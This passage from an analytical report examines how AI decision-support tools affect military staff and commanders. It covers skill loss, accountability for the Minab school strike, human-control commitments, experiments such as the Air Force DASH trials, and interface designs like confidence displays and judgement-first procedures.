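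There is good evidence for the effect on writing. Studies in the review found less variety in college essays by language models than in essays by people, and a loss of stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who could get story ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike than stories written without help. The claim about intelligence analysts is conjecture, because none of this evidence comes from analysts judging an enemy.

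A headquarters might welcome reports that look alike because they are quicker to read, but Dehghani points out that uniform prose removes signs of who wrote it. A commander may have learned that one analyst's "possibly" deserves more attention than another's "certainly", but that knowledge is useless if a model has rewritten both reports.

Mistakes would be more serious if analysts shared them. If three analysts each miss a deception 30 percent of the time and reason independently, all three will miss it in fewer than 3 percent of cases. If they all accept the same model's answer instead, and that model misses 30 percent of deceptions, all three will miss it in 30 percent of cases.

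Some of the best evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced the tool and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. The task is also much more like finding vehicles in drone footage than planning a campaign.

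Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that a commander who keeps deferring to software will gradually lose *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this ability by repeatedly making their own judgments. The argument fits Klein's work on fire commanders and Bainbridge's on operators who only supervise. But the paper relies on Clausewitz and general research on automation, so its claim about commanders remains a hypothesis. It also cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. The West Point experiment found much lower rates, so that figure can't be a general rule.

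Software could also improve commanders' intuition by letting them play many more realistic exercises, provided they made their own decisions before seeing the software's.

A direct test would follow the same staff officers for several years and regularly have them work without the software. None of this research followed military staff over time. The West Point cadets and war college officers each took part once, and Budzyń studied doctors. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat told the publication that, given the pace and urgency, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

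### Agency shared between people and machines

Building on earlier work with Anna Nadibaidze, Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that agency, meaning the capacity to make choices and act, becomes distributed when people and machines work together. Because agency comes from their interaction, the balance can favour the people in one headquarters and the machine in another, even if both use the same software. Bode considers military thinking about responsibility too simple when it assumes, as it usually does, that a person decides and a tool carries out the decision.

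In the simple case of the launcher at the crossroads, contractors labelled the training images, an engineer set the score at which a box appears, a staff officer decided where the drone would search, and an analyst confirmed the box. Before the commander saw anything, these people and the software had determined which objects she could choose from. Software that only organises reports usually leaves more to people than software that predicts the enemy's next move or recommends a response.

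Bode also criticises the habit of listing what people and machines each do best and dividing the work accordingly. Giving tasks to a machine changes the person's job and creates new weaknesses, such as the difficulty of staying alert while monitoring. Some of the contrasts between people and machines are out of date, including the idea that machines cannot say "I don't know", since current language models sometimes do. The argument about interaction doesn't depend on that idea.

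Influencing an outcome is different from having a duty to prevent it. A model has no legal duties, and no court can punish it. People could still use distributed agency as an excuse, blaming each other or the software. But at almost every stage where software influenced the result, some person could have chosen differently, so an investigator who accepts Bode's account has more people to question.

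### The duty to check a target

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a general duty of precaution as customary law (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*).

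What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A captain with ten minutes and one drone can do little, while a general with months to plan can order new satellite images, assign more analysts and have staff update the no-strike list. Kumar cites commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information can extend up the chain of command, potentially to the highest levels.

Governments disagree about how much the duty requires. Several countries, including Australia and France, take it to mean that a force needs accurate intelligence about protected places before it attacks. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, people using force must decide in good faith based on the information they have at the time, and "mere poor military judgment" is not in itself a violation.

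Woodcock and Dorsey fear that AI will lower the standard without anyone changing the law. If armed forces come to regard a thousand strikes a day as normal, a two-hour check may begin to look infeasible, and more civilian deaths may be accepted as reasonable mistakes. This danger is real, but commanders often choose the pace themselves, and a deadline they have set is a poor excuse for skipping a check.

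AI could also raise the standard that commanders are held to. Once a program can compare every fixed target with public maps overnight, a commander who doesn't run it will find it harder to claim that he did everything feasible. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo similarly argues that military planners can configure targeting platforms to flag old data, so failing to do that would itself breach the duty.

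### Negligence spread over many people

Lawyers who have written about Minab disagree about what happens when many people each contribute to a mistake. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer, argues that the Defense Intelligence Agency's role does not relieve anyone else of the duty to verify, which Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander all share. But a lawyer who reviewed the strike using the outdated record would not have discovered the mistake. Orenstein sees this as a sign of systemic failure, in which several people can do roughly what their jobs require and still approve a strike on a school.

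Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, attacking a civilian object is a war crime only if the attacker acts intentionally, and Orenstein thinks even gross negligence falls short. He considers dereliction of duty, an offence in American military law, a more realistic charge because it requires only negligence. Prosecutors would still have to tie the failure to a specific person.

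Bo and Kumar see more room for prosecution. Bo argues that a failure to take precautions can be evidence of intent or recklessness, though it is not a war crime in itself. Bo also argues that the failures at Minab were so obvious that those responsible cannot deny they accepted the risk. Kumar cites rulings of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal that treated recklessness as sufficient, though scholars disagree and the US military generally requires a deliberate act.

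An officer who knows that a record is old and that old records are often wrong, but approves the strike anyway, may be reckless. If three officers each know only one part of this, their organisation has taken a reckless risk, but perhaps none of them has. All three lawyers wrote in March or April 2026, before CNN's sources described commanders bypassing warnings about old intelligence. Those reports make recklessness easier to argue, although a commander who is warned that a record is old may still not know that the building is a school.

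American practice suggests that criminal punishment is unlikely. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged none with a crime, on the grounds that the term "war crimes" usually refers to intentional acts.

AI makes it even harder to assign blame. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* reports that an internal American inquiry attributed the misidentification to human error and not to the technology. The article argues that investigators probably cannot separate the two, because targeting software influences how people process intelligence.

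As Kumar notes, a government that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation for the harm. It owes this whether or not prosecutors can find a guilty officer. Holding the state responsible suits negligence spread over many people better than a trial does, because the government decides how many analysts to employ and how much checking to pay for.

### Human approval, control and command

Orenstein wants a human to remain accountable at the point of approval. This gives investigators someone to question and that person a reason to be careful. Bode warns that a human at the end of the process can be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision.

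An officer's approval can show who is responsible for a strike without showing that anyone judged whether it was right. An officer who has 20 seconds and no access to the evidence can accept responsibility but can't make that judgement. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The officer takes the blame for a system he could barely influence, while the people who decided how fast he had to work avoid it.

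Meaningful human control is the best-known proposal for requiring people to do more than click to approve an attack. Definitions vary, but a 2015 version by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre has three requirements. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the people using it must be properly trained. The 20-second approval would not meet this standard.

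*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the idea of meaningful human control is too restrictive for armed forces because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Its alternative relies on the distinction between control and command in Australian military doctrine. Control is a limited authority over part of what subordinates do, mainly to see that they carry out orders. Command also includes responsibility, accountability, leadership and making decisions.

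The proposal draws on mission command, which originated in the Prussian army and has been adopted by NATO as its overarching philosophy. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. If several drones are searching a valley for launchers, an officer might control them closely by directing each one and checking every detection. An officer exercising command would set the area, the purpose, the time limit and the acceptable risk to the drones, and let the drones divide the work.

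This is a sensible description of how one person could manage many machines, but the comparison with human subordinates is weak on the points that matter most, trust and accountability. In mission command, commanders and subordinates come to trust each other over time. A machine also has no career or liberty to lose, so it cannot be punished for ignoring a limit as a lieutenant can be by court martial. Hepworth and colleagues partly recognise the difficulty, judging that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

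Before relying on an order such as "stay away from inhabited buildings", the commander needs to know how the machine will apply it to a shed with washing outside. To know that, she would need much of the testing and understanding that meaningful human control already requires. The new term may still be useful if it draws attention to the orders and limits that people set hours before an attack, because a final approval cannot correct them.

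The UN group of experts on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments can accept this wording more easily because it doesn't specify how much control each context requires.

### What governments have promised

American policy on autonomous weapons is similarly flexible. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, usually after senior officials have reviewed the weapons. This is looser than Defense One's summary of US policy, which said that humans must select every target. The directive mainly covers weapons, so it offers less guidance on software that recommends a target and leaves the attack to an officer.

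Commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The latest understanding is broader and vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first statement would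 cover a drone choosing a single lorry to attack, but the later two might not.

According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks recorded the leaders' agreement on human control of military AI. China's account of the talks, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. China gives up little by making the promise, since its military newspaper has insisted on human decisions for years. Even a written version would be hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether a person or a program approved an attack.

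What counts as involvement would also matter. Central Command's Admiral Cooper has said that humans make the final decisions on what to shoot. If that was true on the first day of the war with Iran, the strike on the school at Minab would have complied with every version Bessent gave.

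## What experiments on human-machine teams have found

Governments that promise to keep people involved in military decisions usually assume that people and machines decide better together than either would alone. Researchers can test this by giving similar problems to people, to a machine, and to people who can use the machine.

### How to score a team

Suppose an analyst has to say whether each of 100 photographs shows a launcher. She gets 70 right on her own, the software gets 85 right on its own, and she gets 80 right when she can see the software's answers. The software has improved her score by 10 points, but the two together do worse than the software alone. Team gain is the team's score minus the better of the two single scores:

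$$G = T - \max(H, M)$$

$T$ is the team's score, $H$ is the person's and $M$ is the machine's. The gain in this example is 80 − 85 = −5. Comparing the team only with the unaided analyst would show a 10-point improvement, but not that the team scored 5 points lower than the machine alone.

The loss comes from the photographs on which she and the software disagree. Suppose both are right about 62, only the software is right about 23, only the analyst is right about 8, and both are wrong about 7. If she overrules the software 13 times and is right 4 times, the team gets 85 + 4 − 9 = 80 right. With yes-or-no questions like these, a person improves on the machine only if more than half of her overrulings are correct. An analyst who always knew when to overrule the software would raise the team's score to 93.

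A more accurate machine does not always make a better team. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) gives the example of software that looks for roadside bombs. In an illustration with numbers invented for this report, soldiers working alone find 60 of 100 bombs. One model finds 80, including all 60 that the soldiers find, so the team finds 80. A second model finds only 30, but the soldiers would have missed 25 of those, so the team finds 85. Ryseff, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, therefore wants the Pentagon to judge models by what they add to a team.

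He also warns that if teams do worse than the machine alone, the Pentagon will have to choose between removing human oversight and giving an advantage to enemies with fewer scruples. The choice may not be that stark, because an average score weights every mistake equally. An analyst who causes the team to get five more labels wrong but stops one strike on a school may well be worth keeping. An experiment could separately measure whether analysts do stop the worst mistakes.

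### Civilian experiments

The best summary of civilian research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

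In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Across all the experiments, teams tended to do better than either people or the AI alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

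Results also depended on the task. Teams showed an average loss in performance when they chose between options and an average gain when they created something, such as a piece of text. Approving a target is more like choosing, and drafting a course of action is more like creating, so AI is somewhat more promising for planning than for target approval. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, and the average gain in those was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

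Most of these experiments used much weaker AI than today's, but later studies suggest that a stronger model does not automatically make a stronger team. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with only their usual resources scored 74, while GPT-4 by itself scored about 90. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested 1,298 members of the British public on medical scenarios. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people without them. Some users left out important symptoms when describing the case, and others overlooked a correct suggestion in the model's reply.

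As machines improve, a person has fewer chances to overrule them correctly. Based on the scores of Microsoft's medical system and the physicians on the hardest cases, if their errors were independent, the machine would be right about nine times in ten when only one of them was right. A doctor working with that system would need very good reasons to disagree with it.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

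Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI tools with air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The series is called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week experiment, several companies and a team of military programmers write software for a small part of the job. Battle managers try the software, tell the developers what is wrong with it, and use it in simulated combat. The Air Force office developing the service's new command network leads the tests, with help from a training squadron and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In May 2026 the office ran a larger version called MASH, which combined several tools.

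| Experiment | Task | Published result for speed | Published result for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | 7 times faster | Errors about equal to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 16 times faster | Errors about equal to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Up to 90% faster | Valid plans: 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
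| MASH, May 2026 | All three kinds of task in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by an officer's estimate | None yet |

In the first test, described in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers handled a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new AI software. They therefore had more practice by the time they used the AI. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could account for part of the improvement. Having half the crews start with the software would have removed this problem.

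The speed figures for DASH 2 vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the office behind the tests, gave the sixteen-fold figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in plans per second. A commander waiting for the first set of plans would see a 120-fold difference. Neither calculation includes the time a person needs to check the plans.

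Reviewing a machine's solutions could take a person a long time. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review one problem's solutions. Because the tools ranked their solutions, the quality of the first few matters much more than the total number. The Air Force has not published a separate figure for the quality of those top-ranked solutions.

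Claude also said that some of the AI's plans would not work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. Such mistakes are harder to spot than absurd ones because the reviewer has to know how the weapon works. Claude's remark is compatible with the official finding that the software was about as accurate as people, since people's plans contain mistakes too. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

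The tools also suggested options that the airmen would have overlooked. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. Software that fills this gap resembles the second bomb-finding model, which was valuable because it found what the soldiers missed.

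### What the 97 percent figure means

In DASH 3, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools could produce plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

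Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the human crews were at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the crews under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data beforehand, and the people often forgot or misremembered them. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them. The 48 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff performs at its usual work. The test was still relevant to combat, because wars also present tired people with unfamiliar problems.

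The comparison was also between the best of several tools and a typical human performance. Suppose seven tools each produced valid plans 85 percent of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each. Luck alone would raise the top score to about 95 percent on average. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans it judged, so outsiders can't tell how much luck contributed.

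Another reason for caution is that the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool that still ignored the effect of cloud on infrared weapons might have passed DASH 3 without anyone noticing the error.

Henley's account of DASH 3 gives no score for crews who used the tools, so we can't calculate how much they improved on the tools alone. The best tool scored 97 percent, so a crew could have added at most 3 points, but it could have lost many more by rejecting good plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's output "80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. If she was right, people could improve the drafts, and a score for their finished plans would have been more useful than the score for the drafts.

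The Air Force decided which plans were valid, and it has a stake in the success of a network it is developing. But it is also a customer comparing rival suppliers, and Claude was willing to criticise the tools in public. The published results may be biased, but there is no evidence that anyone inflated them. Outside judges could remove most of the doubt by scoring the plans without knowing which came from people.

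Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for real planning. In the Air Force's scheme, drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. MASH went further by linking tools from different companies. One identified objects, a second matched capabilities to them, and a third drafted plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Quality matters even more when tools are linked, because errors accumulate from one tool to the next, as they do when judgments pass through several offices.

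In a later DASH experiment, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no performance figures for it. Ohlund wants future tests to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be closer to real command but harder to score, because competent judges may disagree about which plan is best.

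### US Army staff exercises

The US Army's evidence comes mostly from observing officers taking courses. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the Army War College in July 2025. Both used Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network in at least the first exercise.

The first was a war game about the Pacific. The instructors at first discouraged one team from using AI. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The players realised this about thirty minutes into the game, but one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

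They call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea or number one hears. It can last longer than a simple mistake because people who find a fault in a plan may patch it when they should start again. Mucheberger had nearly the opposite experience with the DASH tools, whose suggestions widened his thinking, possibly because they came as a ranked list, while the War College team fixed on an initial recommendation. No experiment has compared the two arrangements with the same officers.

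In the second exercise, students training as Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply accepted it. But neither the students nor Donovan raised the possible connection with Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said student groups had been neglecting Taiwan since it became less prominent in the news.

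Wilcox and Metcalf conclude, as Hunter and Bowen did, that machines cannot reason abductively. But the students also missed Taiwan, and that does not show that people cannot reason abductively. The exercise is better evidence that a machine and its users can miss the same thing, in which case adding the machine does not help. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential" and report no scores. A newer model given the same scenario might have raised Taiwan at once.

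Supporters of AI in staff training have offered no stronger evidence. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, quotes a January 2026 article about a war game held at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025. According to the article, AI increased the amount of work students completed and helped inexperienced planners apply doctrine more deeply. Delaporte does not say how many students took part, what counted as a good plan or who judged it. The article nevertheless recommends making AI-based war games the default in all the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year.

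The same article claims that the DASH experiments cut evaluation time from several hours to a few minutes. This greatly exaggerates the saving, because people working without AI in DASH 2 and DASH 3 took only about 10 to 19 minutes, according to the Air Force.

Some reports treat the volume of work as a result in itself. In an exercise described in Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with a language model, but had rarely exceeded three in earlier years. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 40 minutes rather than six to read one. The longer summaries may have contained something important, but their length doesn't show that they did. The Army Research Laboratory similarly emphasises the speed of its own planning tool, COA-GPT. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield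 planning* (2026), the tool could reduce planning from days or hours to seconds.

A training exercise can be valuable even if the AI's plans are mediocre. Students who play a scenario five times instead of once may learn more, including when to distrust the software. The college could test this by giving students a new problem without AI at the end of the course and comparing their results with those of a class that had trained the old way.

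### The Chinese battalion assistant

In March 2026 a team led by Bo Huang of China's National University of Defence Technology published a paper in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation* on an AI assistant for battalion commanders. The assistant combines language models with battlefield data to pick out the most important reports and identify missing information. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes the team's test of the assistant against five military experts, who had an average of 12 years' service, in a simulated landing on a hostile beach. With the assistant, the command team acted 43 percent faster "than before". When jamming disrupted communications, the assistant recalled vital data with more than 90 percent accuracy, which the human commanders could not match.

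The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which credits the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the AI made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. In CW Pakistan's version, the 43 percent is instead the difference between a team with the machine and a team without it. Remembering details such as a minefield's location is useful but doesn't guarantee a good decision, and neither account says whether the decisions were good, how the researchers judged them or whether anyone outside the research team did so.

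Five experts is also a very small sample. Even if the assistant had outscored all five, a sixth officer of equal ability would do the same by chance one time in six.

Another reason to treat the press accounts with caution is that an earlier story was disputed. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* ran a story about military AI based on a different paper in the same journal. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the "military AI" in that story did not exist and that its supposed experiments were only prompts and answers. This does not discredit the 2026 paper, but claims that the Chinese army has "deployed" the assistant need better support than second-hand reports. The Defense Post describes it as still in testing.

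The simulated jamming made the test harder than one with perfect communications. Deception would be a different challenge, because jamming leaves an obvious gap in the data, while a decoy adds false data that look normal. None of the published accounts of the American or Chinese tests describes an opponent who tried to fool the software. One of the DASH 2 organisers called the exercise's scenario "a generic red versus blue".

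An opponent like that could reverse a team's results. Suppose that decoys reduced the software's score on the 100 photographs from 85 to 55, and the analyst's from 70 to 65. Always following the software would have been a good policy before the decoys appeared, but the team would now score 10 points lower than if it ignored the software. Decoys might just as well fool people more than machines. To find out, researchers would have to test crews with and without decoys.

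### Machines that model their teammates' beliefs

Good team members keep track of what the others know. If a medic left a corridor before someone marked it as blocked, her team leader should realise she still thinks it is open. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. A classic test for children uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. A child who says Sally will look for it in the box does not yet distinguish what Sally believes from what is true.

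ASIST, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tried to give AI coaches a similar ability. Teams of volunteers searched for casualties in a building simulated in the video game *Minecraft* while a coach watched and gave advice. A coach that uses theory of mind has to record what each player has seen, infer what each believes, predict what they will do next, and speak up when a false belief is about to cause trouble. A simpler coach could announce every new fact to everyone without inferring beliefs or predicting actions.

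Gurney says the ASIST coaches made valuable contributions but criticises the tasks, because teams could do well without much social interaction and a coach therefore had little use for a model of their beliefs. A coach might have helped by giving sensible general advice, such as telling the players to split up. The programme showed that AI can help a team, but did not establish that it helped by modelling beliefs.

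Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. In one experiment, participants responded faster when they saw the same dots as a figure on the screen. Researchers took this to mean that people automatically adopt another's perspective. Others later replaced the figure with an arrow, which has no perspective, and found the same effect.

A fairer test of the ASIST coaches would give each player different information and test every coach with and without its model of the players' beliefs. People in military staffs often know different things, but modeling their beliefs may not be the simplest remedy. A coach that tracked who had seen the analyst's correction about Minab could have warned the people developing targets, but an ordinary link between the two databases could also have done this.

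## Designs, training and rules for managing the gap

Most of the cognitive gap cannot be closed with a fix as simple as linking two databases. Changing what appears on the screen can affect how much people rely on a machine, and training with a system can teach soldiers where its reasoning goes wrong. But only the organisation can give an analyst more time or the authority to stop a strike.

### Showing doubt, age and source

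An uncertainty display is meant to help analysts judge how far to rely on the machine. An analyst might see "launcher 58 percent, crane 31, lorry 11" instead of a plain yellow box. If engineers have checked the scores, the analyst can accept clear cases quickly and spend longer on doubtful ones. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a hypothetical ranked target list that shows a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry.

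Displaying an AI's confidence can change how much people rely on it. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes an experiment on breast cancer care in which low displayed confidence made participants trust the AI less, agree with it less often and take longer to make a diagnosis. It also cites research in which pilots who saw live updates of an AI's confidence were less likely to follow it blindly.

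Confidence scores can make people more careful without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones but decided no better overall, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. An analyst has this problem when fog hides a vehicle from both her and the software. A low score gives her reason to doubt the software's label but doesn't help her identify the vehicle. A headquarters would probably gain more if low scores triggered an action, such as another drone pass.

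Cautious wording is less selective. In other research cited there, hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the advice but no more accurate, presumably because they rejected good answers along with bad ones.

Classifiers' confidence estimates may also be wrong. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) calls them "often dubious", because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

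A target's icon could also show when someone last checked the entry and which original sources support it. The original sources matter because three reports may all repeat one intercepted phone call. CSET warns that a single busy sensor can flood the data, causing both people and computers to rely on it too much. A label could also mark any passage that AI wrote, which might have led officers to question the false report about the Chinese ship sooner. But the bypassed alerts before the Minab strike suggest that a warning achieves little unless a particular person has to act on it.

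### Explanations that people can check

Designers add explanations to narrow the gap, so that users can follow the machine's reasoning and catch its mistakes. But an explanation can raise confidence without improving the decision. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to find the missing piece in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. They were right 37 percent of the time alone, 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 49 percent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer, but it rose after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so most of them would probably have done better to copy its answers.

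A later experiment by the same team gave a very different result. Eighty people each answered ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose six questions that the AI got right and four that it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
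| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the law test, only the people who read a language model's explanations beat the AI's score of 60 percent. In a similar comparison by the same researchers using visual puzzles, people who read a language model's explanation corrected 16 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 38 percent for people who saw probabilities. With 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it is the reverse of the law test result.

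The most likely reason is that one kind of explanation is easier to check than the other. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the text of the question, but an account of a visual pattern may be as hard to verify as the puzzle is to solve. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. An intelligence assessment that links each claim to a report the analyst can open would therefore help more than a paragraph on why a blurred shape resembles a launcher.

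Explanations may also work better if they describe the machine's weak points. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance more than a general account of its reasoning did. But explanations do not always help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. The three groups did not differ in their confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI.

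Even the best group in the law-test experiment failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right a share $a$ of the time, and people accept a share $g$ of its right answers and correct a share $r$ of its wrong ones. They beat the AI only if

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,(1-g)$$

The left side is what people gain by correcting the AI's errors, and the right side is what they lose by rejecting its correct answers. With the best group's figures, people stop improving on the AI's accuracy once it passes about 81 percent. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, they would score about 87 percent. People might well behave differently with a better AI, which is a reason to retest a display whenever the model behind it changes.

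### Asking for the person's judgement first

A judgement-first procedure addresses reliance by making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In the usual laboratory version, described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a person studies the case, records an answer and a level of confidence, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. In a headquarters, the analyst would mark an object as a crane or a launcher before the yellow box appeared. Comparing the first and final answers shows whether the advice helped, which can't be learned from a log of approvals.

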